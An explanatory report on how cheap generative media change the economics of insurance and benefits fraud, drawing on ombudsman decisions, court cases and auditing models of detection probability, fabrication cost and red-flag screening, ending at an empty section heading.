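# How Cheap Generative Media Changes the Economics of Insurance and Benefits Fraud

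## How claims are paid and where fraud enters

Insurance fraud is deception meant to get money that an insurer does not owe under the policy. Benefit fraud is the same conduct aimed at a public program such as disability or unemployment support. Both are old. *Insurance Fraud* (Derrig, 2002) describes organized fakers of the late nineteenth century who slipped on banana peels and collected as much as $500 a fall from railway companies. The supply of false evidence has changed recently because generative AI, software that produces pictures, documents, speech and video on request, can invent evidence or alter a genuine original. The results are called synthetic media. Insurers and benefit agencies decide many claims using photographs, papers and phone calls, so it matters where these enter a decision.

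### A car claim and a benefit claim

Suppose a driver backs into a post, dents her rear door and reports it through her insurer's app. The insurer checks whether the policy was in force that day, whether it covers her and this kind of damage, and how much of the bill she must pay herself. She uploads photographs of the door, and a garage sends a repair estimate for £1,400.

Next, software, a clerk or both screen the claim for red flags, which are signs more common in false claims than in honest ones, such as a policy bought days before the loss. Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reported in 2025 that insurers already use AI to sort incoming claims and look for fraud. Derrig, then vice president of research at the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts, describes the sorting as a triage. "Express" claims go straight to payment and "target" claims get a closer look. The rest, about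 20 percent of personal injury protection claims in Massachusetts, are "duds" that never lead to a payment. Simple rules are enough for this stage, and Derrig would keep more complex statistical models for the target claims, since every further piece of information costs the insurer money.

If the claim for the dented door isn't flagged, the insurer may pay it automatically, without a person examining it. Many insurers do this for claims below a set value, according to the InsurTech Insights article *UK Insurance Fraud Surges as AI Tools Aid in Falsifying Claims*, though the article relies on a survey by Sprout.ai, which sells claims software. Otherwise the claim goes to a handler, or adjuster, who can question the estimate, ask for more pictures, negotiate a lower payment or send an engineer to inspect the car. A handler who suspects deception refers the claim to the insurer's special investigation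 unit, which interviews the claimant and checks the story with garages, banks and other insurers. Few suspicious claims are prosecuted, so insurers have to resolve nearly all of them themselves. Between 1991 and 2000, the Massachusetts bureau received 17,274 referrals, opened 3,349 cases and saw 293 of them through to the end of a prosecution.

Public benefit claims involve different checks. A disability applicant has to show who they are, then that they meet the program's conditions (residence, income, a medical condition of a certain severity), and later that they still meet them. An insurer pays for a dent once, but an agency pays a benefit every month until it reviews the case or the recipient reports a change, so an unreported change can bring years of payments.

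Private disability insurance works in much the same way. *Ombudsman news* (2002), a bulletin from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, describes the case of a Mr G. His insurer accepted his claim in March 1992, paid him monthly and reviewed his case from time to time. He told a visiting doctor that he spent most of the day sitting down and had not driven for two to three months. Investigators who filmed him in the weeks around that visit saw him driving long distances, loading shopping and jet-washing his car. The insurer stopped the payments, and the ombudsman agreed with that decision. Mr G had not forged anything, and his own doctor, apparently unaware of the film, wrote a letter for him saying that his condition had worsened. In claims of this kind, the weak point is often the patient's own account, which a doctor records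 in good faith.

### What counts as fraud

A claim is fraudulent when it contains a falsehood that matters to the outcome and the person behind it means to deceive the payer into paying money it does not owe. The Financial Ombudsman Service's 2002 guidance focused on intent to deceive and the wish to be paid more than is due, and added that a handler's own conviction that a claimant acted in bad faith is not proof.

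A false claim made without intent to deceive is an error, not fraud. In *DRN-5889886* (2026), a published decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service, Mrs A had lost jewelry worth over £14,000 in a burglary. Her proofs of purchase included a receipt for a £250 pendant that had already supported another person's claim five years earlier. Her insurer cancelled the policy for dishonesty. She explained that she had lent a copy of the receipt to her daughter-in-law and forgotten about it. The ombudsman thought a mistake was just as likely as a lie, since it made no sense to risk the whole claim for one pendant. Benefit agencies use a wider category, the improper payment, which includes both fraud and error.

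Disagreement over value is not fraud either. Many people think their car is worth more than the insurer's engineer does, and the 2002 guidance allows them to dispute the valuation. The *Insurance Fraud Guidelines for the Financial Ombudsman Service Cases*, an undated briefing from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), goes much further. It treats a burglary victim as bargaining if he names a high figure because he expects the insurer to reduce it, but as cheating if he lists things he never owned. I would not rely on that distinction today.

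The test in the briefing was whether the claimant knew that ordinary people would call the conduct dishonest, whereas the ombudsman in Mrs A's case asked only whether ordinary people would call it dishonest. Someone who pads a claim because "everyone does it" might not have been dishonest under the older test but could be under the newer one.

How much proof a payer needs depends on what it wants to do. Derrig would reserve the word fraud for crimes provable beyond reasonable doubt. The ombudsman asks whether fraud is more likely than not, which is enough to justify refusing a claim. People also differ in what they find suspicious. Derrig cites an exercise in which four sets of reviewers read Massachusetts injury claims. Each set suspected fraud in 5 to 10 percent of the claims, but no claim drew suspicion from all four. Published counts of detected fraud, meaning claims that a payer has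 found or judged to be fraudulent, therefore depend on the standard of proof and on who reviewed the claims.

### Invented claims, exaggerated claims and who makes them

An invented claim, or hard fraud, is a claim for a loss that never happened, such as a staged collision. An exaggerated claim, also called soft fraud, padding or build-up, inflates the value of a real loss. Most research finds exaggerated claims more common, according to the review *Moral, social, and economic dimensions of insurance claims fraud*. A claims controller at the British insurer LV= told Financial Reporter, for *Working together to fight home insurance fraud*, that exaggerated loss is the most common reason for sending a home claim to the fraud team.

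English law treats an inflated claim like an invented one, and the claimant loses all of it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-4111952* (2023), a company had suffered a genuine burglary. It listed 66 stolen items worth just under £80,000, and its insurer offered just under £50,000 because the company was underinsured. Security footage then made the insurer doubt that the goods could have fitted in the thief's bag. The company submitted a new list of 58 items worth just under £65,000, could not explain why the two lists differed so much, and received nothing. American insurers have more flexibility. The law firm Debevoise, in *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), reports that they often pay the undisputed part of a claim when proof of fraud is not definitive, and refuse the whole claim when the signs are strong. Refusing a claim is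 risky because a court may later find that the insurer treated an honest customer in bad faith.

People who repair a claimant's property, or who treat or represent the claimant, can also commit fraud, known as provider fraud. A garage might charge for parts it never fitted, or a clinic might bill for treatment it never gave. Provider fraud can hurt the customer too. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4834764*, a landlord complained that his insurer had rejected a water-damage claim because it believed his managing agent had forged invoices for more than the real costs. Impostors pretend to be the claimant, either to open a claim in a stranger's name or to divert a payment already due. The useful fakes for them are an identity document or a voice clone (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person), and they may not need a photograph of damage.

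### Three hard cases

Synthetic media make it easy for a piece of evidence to be false while the claim behind it is true, or partly true.

Suppose the driver with the dented door uses an editing tool to make the dent look deeper before she sends the photograph. The accident was real and the policy valid, but this is an exaggerated claim because she knowingly sends a false picture to get more than the repair costs. Debevoise illustrates the technique with before-and-after pictures of minor car damage. The British insurer Admiral has also released a manipulated image, which autotrade.ie reproduced in *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims*.

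The penalty for padding a claim can be many times the amount added. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5724096* (2025), Miss A had already received £8,003 for her car when she argued that she had paid £8,995 for it. Her invoice showed signs of alteration, and the garage put the price at £7,650. She denied tampering with the invoice, but the ombudsman allowed the insurer to pursue her for the whole £8,003. Editing alone would not have this effect. If the driver had only brightened a dark photograph so that the real dent showed, the estimate would have stayed at £1,400 and she would have gained nothing she wasn't owed.

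A harder case is when a burglary victim asks an AI tool to recreate a lost receipt, with the right shop, date and price, for a laptop he really owned. The problem predates AI: the Financial Ombudsman Service warned in 2002 that insurers who demand a receipt for every item tempt customers to make substitutes, and its *ombudsman news* (2004) gave the forged replacement receipt as the classic example of "immaterial" fraud.

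The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Versloot Dredging BV and anr v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016). Shipowners had claimed about €3.2 million after a flood wrecked an engine, and had told their insurers something untrue about a bilge alarm. The lie had no bearing on whether the insurers owed the money. The justices held by four to one that such a "collateral lie" does not forfeit the claim. Lord Sumption's test, quoted in Quadrant Chambers' *Supreme Court rules that a “collateral lie” does not lead to forfeiture*, is whether the claim would have been "equally recoverable whether it was true or false". Lord Mance, dissenting, would have barred any claim where the lie, at the time of telling, significantly improved the claimant's prospects. A recreated receipt might well bar a claim under his test, because its purpose is to improve those prospects.

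On the majority's reasoning, the laptop owner should be paid, and a recent decision supports that result. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5955441* (2026) concerns Miss H, who retyped a builder's quotations because the original format looked wrong, without changing the sums or the work. Her insurer called the documents fraudulent. The ombudsman saw no attempt to gain from them, noted that the insurer had apparently never contacted the builder, and told the insurer to reconsider the claim and pay her £500 for distress.

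Altering a document can be risky even for a claimant with a real loss. Mr A, in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4966568* (2024), lost cash to pickpockets abroad and altered a phone bill that his insurer wanted as proof of address. He argued that the change brought him no benefit. The ombudsman still upheld the insurer's refusal to pay and an entry on a shared fraud register, partly because he had changed more than he admitted and because his address was what the insurer was trying to verify.

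A forged document looks the same whether or not the purchase behind it was real. The ABI briefing gives two examples. One man had a friend forge the lost certificate for a stolen Rolex, and the ombudsman upheld his complaint because the genuine certificate later turned up. Another claimant, seeking £10,000 for jewelry, submitted a receipt dated 1979 that bore a telephone code from the 1990s, described it as a duplicate, and lost.

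In the last case, an honest person dictates an account of an accident to a chatbot, which returns a fuller version that presents a guess about the other car's speed as an observation. *How should the industry adapt to AI written insured submissions*, in Insurance Times, calls this non-deliberate misrepresentation. The title of Hughes's (2026) column, *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, is an overstatement under the definition above, because a claimant who has not noticed the change has made an error without intending to deceive.

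Claimants usually confirm their statements, which makes it harder to blame a chatbot for false ones. The ombudsman held it against the burgled company that it had repeatedly vouched for its first list. Recklessness can also count as dishonesty. In *Versloot*, the shipowners speculated about the alarm and presented the speculation as something the crew had told them, which the trial judge called a reckless untruth. A chatbot can also present a guess as a reported fact. A claimant who reads such a statement, sees that it raises the payment and lets it stand has exaggerated the claim.

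### Why photographs replaced visits

An adjuster who inspects a car in person can touch the dent, look underneath and compare the damage with the post the driver says it hit. That visit costs roughly the same whatever the size of the claim. High-value claims still get a loss adjuster, Insurance Times reports, but sending an inspector to every £2,000 claim is uneconomical. Regulation also favors speed, because British insurers must handle claims promptly and fairly and must not reject them unreasonably (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN 5767491*). Phone cameras gave insurers a cheap alternative, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft (2025) observes that customers increasingly support their claims with images of damage.

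Inspection is slow and expensive, but it can reveal inconsistencies in a claim. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5751415*, an insurer agreed to treat a car as a total loss based on the damage described, then refused to pay after an engineer examined both vehicles and found that the damage did not fit the account given. In *DRN-5746872*, also from the Service, the insurer refused a claim in February 2025 for a loss in July 2024, after an inspection, interviews and requests for information. No insurer could routinely investigate a claim for a £1,400 door this way, and honest customers would not welcome it.

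Payers could rely on remote evidence because an honest claimant could easily photograph a dent, while a dishonest one had to find a damaged car, persuade a garage to write a false estimate or forge a convincing letterhead. Economists call the burden of faking evidence falsification cost, or more plainly fabrication cost, written *f*. Generative tools lower *f* for images and documents but leave the honest claimant's costs unchanged. As eWeek notes in *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims Aviva Fraud Hits £233M*, AI can raise costs without creating a new type of fraud, by making familiar types cheaper, faster and easier to repeat. This raises the question of what claimants do, and what payers should do, when the evidence that decides ordinary claims is easy to fake.

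## The claimant's calculation and the insurer's

### When cheating pays

Economic models of fraud start from a person who weighs what cheating might bring in against what it might cost. Take someone who has had no accident and is thinking of inventing one, and suppose this person is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome in money counts. The insurer pays a sum *t* if it accepts the claim. With probability *q* it catches the lie and refuses to pay, and the claimant loses a further amount, the penalty *k*. The false evidence costs *f* to produce whether or not the claim succeeds. The expected gain from cheating is

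(1 − *q*)*t* − *qk* − *f*

and cheating pays while that sum is above zero. Setting it to zero and solving for *q* gives the critical detection probability, the chance of being caught at which cheating stops paying:

*q* = (*t* − *f*) / (*t* + *k*)

*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) studied car theft and collision claims at a large European insurer, which paid €1,284 on an average claim. If a cheat who is caught loses three times that sum on top of the refused payment, and faking the evidence is free, the critical probability is 0.25. An insurer that catches one invented claim in four therefore removes the expected profit from cheating. If the evidence costs €200 to fake, catching 21 percent is enough.

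Standard auditing models leave out the cost of fabrication and assume that anyone can file a false claim for nothing. This report adds the term *f* for that cost to follow the effect of generative tools. The addition is useful because, according to *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), models that can find odd patterns in claims images can also fabricate damage, and easy access to them opens up schemes that used to require technical skill.

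The threefold penalty is also an assumption, and the critical probability depends heavily on it. If *k* equals the payment, the critical probability with free evidence is 0.5. With no penalty it is 1, because a cheat who risks only a refusal has nothing to lose. What *k* includes varies by country. *Insurance Claims Fraud*, by Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner, reports that in Germany an insurer can charge a detected cheat for the investigation and its administration. The cheat may also face court costs and often cannot buy cover from that insurer again.

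The calculation is different for exaggerated claims because the claimant has a genuine entitlement to lose. Call the real loss *x* and the padding *e*. Under the English rule, which takes away the whole claim, the critical probability becomes (*e* − *f*) / (*e* + *x* + *k*). Miss A, the driver with the altered invoice, stood to gain £992 and put £8,003 at risk. Even with free evidence and no further penalty, padding of that size stops being profitable once the insurer catches 11 percent of it. Under the same conditions, inventing a claim would be profitable unless detection was certain. Forfeiture therefore strongly deters padding but does not deter invention. It deters padding less in the United States, where insurers often pay the undisputed part of a claim.

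The critical probability is lower for people who dislike risk, as most do, and for people who dislike cheating itself, as many do. In the first example, a risk-neutral person would stop at a detection probability of 0.25, while a person with €20,000 and logarithmic utility, a common way of modeling caution, would stop at about 0.23. Economists call the discomfort of cheating the moral cost. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), a theoretical paper on people who can falsify a score or certificate, counts both discomfort from lying and differences in skill at gaming the system as part of the cost of falsification.

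### Claims an insurer can check and claims it cannot

The insurer's options depend on whether an investigation can establish the truth. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) sorts the literature into two families on this basis. In models of costly state verification, the insurer can learn what happened by paying an audit cost, *c*, and has to decide which claims are worth auditing. At the European insurer, an audit cost €280, including investigators, lawyers and overheads. The simplest models assume that an audit always finds the truth.

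In models of costly state falsification, the claimant spends money or effort to make a loss look larger than it was, and an audit cannot uncover the true loss. The insurer sees only the amount claimed, so its one remaining tool is the payment itself. The usual example is a sore neck after a collision, because a doctor has little evidence beyond the patient's account. Some of the same reasoning applies to public funds. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (2026) treats the effort that applicants put into misleading signals as a lying cost, and uses costly signals to screen them. This kind of screening weakens as misleading signals take less effort to produce.

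A claim for a dented car belongs to the first family while an engineer can still inspect the car. For a lost ring, the insurer can examine only the photograph and the receipt. If a claimant can forge both well enough, the claim moves into the second family, however much the insurer is willing to spend. *Hardball and the soft touch* (Bond and Crocker, 1997) explores a middle case, in which the claimant can spend resources to make verification more expensive. A consistent set of false photographs, invoices and messages might do that even if an investigator could eventually detect the forgery.

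### Underpaying what is easy to inflate

Crocker and Tennyson (2002) concluded in *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* that when audits cannot deter exaggeration, a liability insurer should raise its payment by less than a dollar for each extra dollar claimed. The increase should be smallest where claims are easiest to inflate.

In an example with invented numbers, adding *e* euros to a claim costs the claimant *e*²/800 euros in effort and false paperwork, so each further euro costs more to add than the last. If the insurer pays every claimed euro in full, the claimant adds €400, the point at which faking one more euro costs a euro. If the insurer pays 70 cents for each extra euro, the claimant stops at €280. If the cost of faking then halves, the claimant adds €560 at the 70-cent rate, and the insurer would have to pay only 35 cents for each extra euro to bring the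 padding back to €280.

The reduced rate also underpays honest claimants with larger losses. Underpaid claimants argue and sue, some for bad faith. In the model, the costs of these disputes limit how far the insurer can reduce the rate.

To test the prediction, the researchers used a 1987 survey in which 34 insurers reported the car injury claims they had closed in a two-week period. According to the trade-press report *Study* (Hays, 2002), the researchers left out states with no-fault insurance and examined about 13,000 claims. They compared injuries that are hard to verify with injuries that a doctor can see. For each extra dollar of medical bills and other financial loss, insurers paid about 71 cents when the injury was a sprain and 78 cents when it was something like a fracture or a burn. They paid 71 cents when the claim included lost wages and 80 cents when it did not. Claims for lost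 wages need little paperwork, and a claimant can increase them by staying off work.

Those figures leave out general damages, the award for pain and suffering, which tends to grow with the financial loss. The University of Michigan Business School press release *Study Shows Insurers Underpay Claims To Discourage Fraud* includes them and puts the increase in the total payment at $1.02 per dollar claimed for sprains and $1.54 for other injuries. For wage claims, the increases were $1.03 for sprains and $1.60 for other injuries. The gap between sprains and other injuries is much wider on this measure. But a claimant with a sprain who inflated the bills by a dollar still got slightly more than a dollar back, so the discount reduced the reward for padding but did not eliminate it.

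The insurance industry rejected the interpretation. "We would not agree there is a conscious strategy to underpay," Dave Snyder of the American Insurance Association told Hays, arguing that serious injuries receive more generous treatment. An earlier version of the paper by Crocker and Tennyson reports that the findings hold up against alternative explanations. Insurers' intentions cannot be determined from the data, but a discount has the same effect on a claimant whether it comes from deliberate strategy or adjusters' habitual doubts about neck pain.

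The evidence is also old, and it concerns people claiming against someone else's insurer. An insurer that underpays its own customers has more to lose. Müller and colleagues cite research finding that policyholders who had experienced delay or underpayment were more likely to commit fraud, which suggests that underpaying claims can weaken the moral reluctance to cheat that the practice relies on. If a false photograph becomes as easy to produce as a false complaint about a sore neck, the model predicts that insurers will discount photographed losses in the same way, but a study of injury claims from 1987 cannot show that they would.

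### Auditing without a commitment

Where audits do work, the insurer still has to convince customers that it will carry them out. Suppose it announces that it will audit a quarter of all claims, enough to make cheating unprofitable in the example above. If everyone believes this, nobody cheats, and the insurer wastes €280 on every audit. It would do better to stop auditing without telling anyone, and customers can work that out, so they have reason to doubt the announcement.

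Schiller (2003), in *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems*, works out where this reasoning leads, building on earlier models by other economists. In his model, all customers are alike, audits are perfect, and the insurer decides whether to audit only after a claim arrives. If nobody cheated, the insurer would not audit, so everybody would want to cheat. But if everybody cheated, the insurer would audit every claim, and the cheating would stop. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for some customers to cheat and the insurer to audit some claims at random.

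Two conditions determine how often customers cheat and how often the insurer audits. The insurer audits at random only if auditing and paying cost it the same on average. An audit costs *c* and saves *t* when the claim is false, so the false share of claims must equal *c*/*t*. With the European insurer's figures, that is 280/1,284, or 22 percent. Customers cheat some of the time, rather than always or never, only if cheating and honesty are equally attractive. The insurer must therefore audit at exactly the critical detection probability, which is 25 percent when evidence is free and the penalty is threefold.

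The fabrication cost *f* appears only in the second condition. When it falls from €200 to nothing, the insurer has to audit 25 percent of claims instead of 21 percent, but the false share stays at 22 percent because the insurer responds. Cheaper fakes tempt more people to file false claims, which makes auditing more worthwhile, and the insurer audits more until the temptation is gone. Honest customers are investigated more often, but their premium does not change, because in this model it depends only on the payment, the audit cost and the chance of an accident.

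A higher audit cost has the opposite effect. If better fakes doubled the cost of an audit to €560, the false share would double to 44 percent, because the insurer would tolerate more fraud before paying for one.

In the same model, Schiller finds that competing insurers would promise to pay *more* than the customer's loss. A larger payment makes cheating more tempting, but it also gives the insurer a stronger reason to audit, and the second effect reduces the false share, since *c*/*t* falls as *t* rises. A larger payment helps only if it leads the insurer to audit more. The advice for sprains is the opposite because an audit there reveals nothing, so paying more only rewards padding.

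### What red flags add

No insurer audits entirely at random. Dionne and colleagues worked out how to use red flags by studying 857 files that claims handlers at a European insurer had referred to its investigators. The investigators found established or suspected fraud in 673 of them. The researchers compared these with about 1,000 files that had raised no suspicion. Thirteen yes-or-no red flags helped to predict fraud. The strongest were an alert from an expert, an alert from an outside organization, and falsified documents or duplicated bills. Others included a policy bought suspiciously close to the loss and a claimant who pressed hard for a quick settlement.

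Thirteen flags can combine in 8,192 ways. The researchers estimated how much more common each combination was in false claims than in honest ones, and ranked the combinations. The insurer's best policy is to audit every claim above a certain point in the ranking and pay the rest. Audits still seem random to customers who cannot see the ranking.

The insurer's costs were lowest with the cut-off set at a combination 3.2 times as common in false claims as in honest ones. If 8 percent of all claims are false, a claim at the cut-off has a 22 percent chance of being false, which is again *c*/*t*. Below the cut-off, the average audit costs more than it recovers.

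This rule flags 67 percent of false claims (the detection rate φ) and 4 percent of honest ones (the false-flag rate δ). The insurer handled about 500,000 claims in the period, of which 40,000 were false and cost it €51 million. Under the rule, it would spend €13 million auditing about 46,000 claims and refuse false claims worth €34 million. The net saving would be €21 million, or 41 percent of the cost of false claims. About 58 percent of the audits would find fraud, and the rest would investigate about 19,000 honest customers.

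The detection rate of 0.67 is probably an overestimate, because it measures how well the flags pick out claims that investigators had already recognized as suspicious. A fake that fooled everyone would have been recorded as an honest claim.

Such fakes could also weaken the flags. Dionne and colleagues extended their model to cheats who can sometimes "switch off" a red flag, for instance by supplying a document that no longer looks false. In the simplest version, where all cheats are equally good at this, a flag remains useful as long as it still appears more often in false claims than in honest ones. For example, if a flag appears in 30 percent of false claims and 3 percent of honest ones, and cheats can switch it off four times in five, it still appears in 6 percent of false claims and remains useful. If they succeed 19 times in 20, it appears in only 1.5 percent, and a claim with the flag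 is then more likely to be honest than one without it.

When manipulation is limited, auditing by red flags remains the best policy, but the insurer catches fewer false claims for the same number of honest customers audited. The simple version of the model assumes that skill at manipulation is unrelated to willingness to cheat. The researchers concede that, over time, the least scrupulous people would have the most reason to learn to manipulate, which would make the loss worse.

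The published figures can be extended to lower values of the detection rate φ, keeping the share of false claims at 8 percent and the false-flag rate at 4 percent. The insurer's saving drops to about €11 million at φ = 0.40 and about €3 million at φ = 0.20, and it disappears at about φ = 0.13. It shrinks proportionally faster than φ because the insurer still spends about €5 million auditing honest customers, however many cheats it catches. This calculation does not estimate actual detection rates for synthetic media.

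### Screening when claimants respond

Those savings assume that the number of false claims stays the same when the insurer gets worse at finding them. Schiller instead lets both claimants and the insurer adjust, in a model where the insurer's screening system flags a share φ of false claims and a share δ of honest ones.

The insurer now audits only flagged claims, and it audits them at random, so 22 percent of the *flagged* claims must be false. Start with 1,000 honest claims. The system flags 40 of them, and for 22 percent of the flagged pile to be false it must also contain about 11 false claims. If the system flags 67 percent of false claims, 11 flagged ones imply about 17 in total. If it flags only 40 percent, they imply 28. In general, the false share of all claims is

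δ*c* / (φ*t* − (φ − δ)*c*)

which gives 1.6 percent at φ = 0.67 and 2.7 percent at φ = 0.40. Screening cuts fraud dramatically compared with the 22 percent in the model without it, and a weaker system allows more fraud. The cause is the insurer's own incentive. When fewer false claims reach the flagged pile, auditing the pile pays less well, and the insurer relaxes until enough extra cheats have joined to make it worthwhile again.

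This works only while the insurer can reach the critical detection probability by auditing flagged claims alone. With free evidence and the threefold penalty, it needs to catch 25 percent of false claims. If the system flags only 20 percent of them, cheating stays profitable even when the insurer audits every flagged claim. More people cheat until the unflagged claims are worth auditing too, which requires 22 percent of them to be false. Of the 1,000 honest claims, 960 are unflagged, so there must be about 268 unflagged false claims. Since these are 80 percent of all false claims, the total is about 335, and the false share of all claims rises to 25 percent. This is higher than it would be without screening, because the flagged claims contain a higher proportion of false ones than the rest.

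The table shows these results for the European insurer's average payment and audit cost, with δ at 0.04, a penalty of three times the payment, and free evidence. The saving column comes from the calibration by Dionne and colleagues, extended to lower detection rates, and the other columns come from the equilibrium in Schiller.

| Detection rate φ | Saving if 8% of claims stay false | False share when claimants respond | Flagged claims audited | Honest claims audited |
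|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | €21 million | 1.6% | 37% | 1.5% |
| 0.40 | about €11 million | 2.7% | 63% | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | about €3 million | about 25% | all, plus 6% of unflagged claims | 10% |

Fabrication cost also affects the model through the threshold. Suppose the system flags 22 percent of false claims. When evidence costs €200 to fake, the insurer needs to catch 21 percent, so the system is just good enough and the false share is about 5 percent. When faking evidence is free, the insurer needs to catch 25 percent, so the system falls short and the false share jumps to about 26 percent. If the system's detection rate is not near the threshold, cheaper fakes only lead to more audits.

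Schiller also asks who would pay for a screening system. Price competition keeps premiums down to the cost of each additional policy, so an insurer cannot recover a large fixed cost. He proposes an outside supplier that builds one system and charges by the claim. The charge is affordable only if many policyholders share the cost, which would explain why detection systems appear in large markets such as car insurance. A payer in a small line of business may therefore never have had a good screening system.

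### Claimants with different consciences

The jump to 25 percent depends on all claimants being alike, because people who face the same gains and losses all switch between honesty and fraud at the same detection probability. The European insurer's figures suggest that people differ. Without screening, the formula *c*/*t* predicts that 22 percent of its claims would be false, but the estimated share was 8 percent. At 8 percent, auditing a claim picked at random recovers €103 on average and costs €280, so an insurer without red flags would not audit. If claimants were identical and had no qualms about fraud, fraud would then grow until audits recovered their cost.

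Dionne and colleagues explain honesty by assuming that each customer has a moral cost of cheating, which the insurer cannot observe. A customer cheats if this cost is below a certain level, and that level falls as the chance of detection rises. Only a few people are close to that level, so a fall in the detection rate from 0.26 to 0.24 adds a few cheats, whereas in Schiller's model it would add many. Dionne and colleagues also assume that the insurer's existing checks deter no one, which means that the 8 percent already includes everyone willing to cheat when there is little to fear. If that is right, and nothing else changes, a poor screening system cannot push the false share up to 25 percent.

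The researchers note, however, that their moral cost can also stand for practical obstacles, such as the price of striking a deal with a garage, and the cost of fabrication fits there too. When it falls, people held back mainly by practical obstacles start to cheat, and fraud rises at every level of auditing. The insurer's best response is to audit more. The best policy was to audit 6 percent of claims in one group of customers, where about 6 percent were false, and 16 percent in a group without damage cover for their own cars, where 10 percent were false.

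The two models therefore predict different effects from cheap fakes. If claimants are identical, the insurer's response offsets nearly all of the effect, and fraud stays about where it was. If claimants differ in how reluctant they are to cheat, fraud and audits both rise, by an amount that depends on how many people stayed honest because forgery was difficult rather than because they thought it wrong. The second model fits the 8 percent better, and under it, evidence on people's reluctance to cheat matters as much as evidence on the quality of fakes.

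Deterrence also changes which audits are worth making, because the insurer should audit some claims even though it expects to lose money on them. Suppose 1,000 claims have red flags that put the chance of fraud at 15 percent. Auditing them costs €280,000 and stops 150 false claims worth about €193,000, a loss of about €87,000. But each false claim deterred saves the insurer about €610 on average, since at a detection rate of 0.67 it would have paid a third of such claims and spent €280 auditing each of the others. If auditing the flagged claims dissuades 143 of the 40,000 people who would otherwise cheat, the audits break even. Dionne and colleagues prove a general version of this result for red flags that divide claims finely enough. Their figure of €21 million excludes deterrence, so on their account it understates the gain.

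The researchers advise against running the special investigation unit as a profit center, because a unit that has to cover its costs would drop the loss-making audits and weaken the deterrent. A flat bonus for each cheat caught is also flawed, because it draws investigators to the groups where fraud is easiest to find, so they would pay a larger bonus where success is rarer.

Loss-making audits again raise the problem of credibility, because once claims have been filed it is too late to deter them, and the insurer could save money by skipping those audits. Schiller reviews ways to commit insurers to auditing. An agency funded by all insurers could bear part of the audit costs, but insurers that compete on price could not recover their contributions. An outside investigator could work under a contract that rewards auditing, but the insurer could privately renegotiate the contract after publishing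 it. An insurer that sees a red flag may also be tempted to offer the claimant a reduced settlement to avoid paying for an audit. This saves the insurer money at the time, but future cheats learn that the most they risk is a smaller payment.

Deterrence also depends on what people believe about audits. Dionne and colleagues show that their conclusions still hold if customers do not know the true audit rate and learn about it from publicity or from the experiences of people they know. An audit rule that potential cheats never learn about in either way would not deter them.

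A public agency can commit to an audit policy more easily if the policy is a published rule. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study a payer that announces in advance how likely it is to audit each kind of report. Their example is Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit whose conditions include having less than $2,000 in countable assets. They assume that applicants settle on whichever stable pattern of lying is worst for the payer, so their results are worst-case guarantees.

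In the best policy, the chance of an audit rises with the payment *t* that a report would bring. That chance is (*t* − *u*) divided by everything a caught liar forfeits, where *u* is what a liar can still expect to gain. This is the critical detection probability with *u* in place of *f*. Applicants whose honest payment would be below *u* lie, and everyone else tells the truth. The best policy may therefore leave some lying in place, because removing it would cost more in audits than it saved. Müller and colleagues similarly conclude that an insurer that minimizes its costs does not always want to eliminate fraud.

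In the same model, if one kind of report is less risky than the others for the money it brings, every liar chooses it. An insurer creates such an option when it automatically pays claims below a fixed limit. Müller and colleagues warn that auditing only claims above a threshold becomes very ineffective once policyholders or repair shops know about it. Occasional random audits below the limit would remove part of the advantage of small false claims, and their deterrent effect could make them worthwhile even if they rarely caught anyone.

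## What generative tools make cheaper, and what they do not

The models above treat the fabrication cost *f* as a single sum. In practice, faking evidence takes money, time and some skill. Some schemes also need accomplices, and many run the risk that a witness will contradict the story. Lying also has a moral cost. Generative tools cut some of these costs almost to nothing and leave others unchanged.

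### What a false claim used to take

A British travel insurance case shows how much work a large fraud could involve before chatbots and image generators became common. According to the police release in Insurance Edge's *Jail Time For Insurance Fraudster Who Claimed 300K* (2026), a man from Reading claimed more than £300,000 from three companies between October 2020 and February 2022. He reported food poisoning at a resort in Antigua, and later a road accident there that had supposedly injured his family. To support these stories, he invented doctors, websites and treatment records, and he opened bank accounts and filed claims under aliases. Investigators found Spanish passports, bank cards and date stamps in his car. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison.

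Little of this was expensive, but it must have taken a lot of time and some knowledge of what medical paperwork looks like. Other fraudsters needed less. Araullo (2025), in *'It was deepfakes setting me up' claims insurance scammer*, describes a Bradford man who said he had damaged a rented Range Rover in California in 2019. His insurer paid £59,987 on a claim that rested on fake Los Angeles police documents and car photographs from an auction site. Copying such photographs was free long before anyone could generate new ones. An informer gave him away, and although he blamed deepfakes, investigators established that he had not left the UK at the time.

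As the informer in that case shows, anyone who knows about a false claim, such as a garage owner who writes the estimate or a friend who poses as a witness, can report it or give it away under questioning. In the earlier formula, this risk is part of the detection probability *q*. For the European insurer's average claim, with a threefold penalty, the payment and the penalty add up to €5,136, so a helper who raises the chance of detection by five percentage points costs the cheat about €257 on average, before taking any share of the money. That is more than the €200 used earlier as an example of fabrication cost. Software that writes the estimate or the witness statement spares the cheat both the added risk and the helper's share.

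The cost of faking evidence also sets a minimum size for profitable claims, because forging a €300 invoice takes about as much work as forging one for €10,000. Suppose the evidence costs €200 to fake and the penalty is again three times the payment. An invented claim for €200 is then never profitable. A claim for €500 is profitable only if the insurer catches fewer than 15 percent of such claims, and one for €10,000 only if it catches fewer than 24.5 percent. If the evidence is free, the threshold is 25 percent for claims of any size. The same applies to padding a real claim. Someone who wouldn't spend £150 on a false estimate to add £100 to a repair bill might spend two minutes faking a photograph. Cheap fakes therefore change the calculation most for small claims, which insurers are also most likely to settle automatically.

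### Pictures of damage

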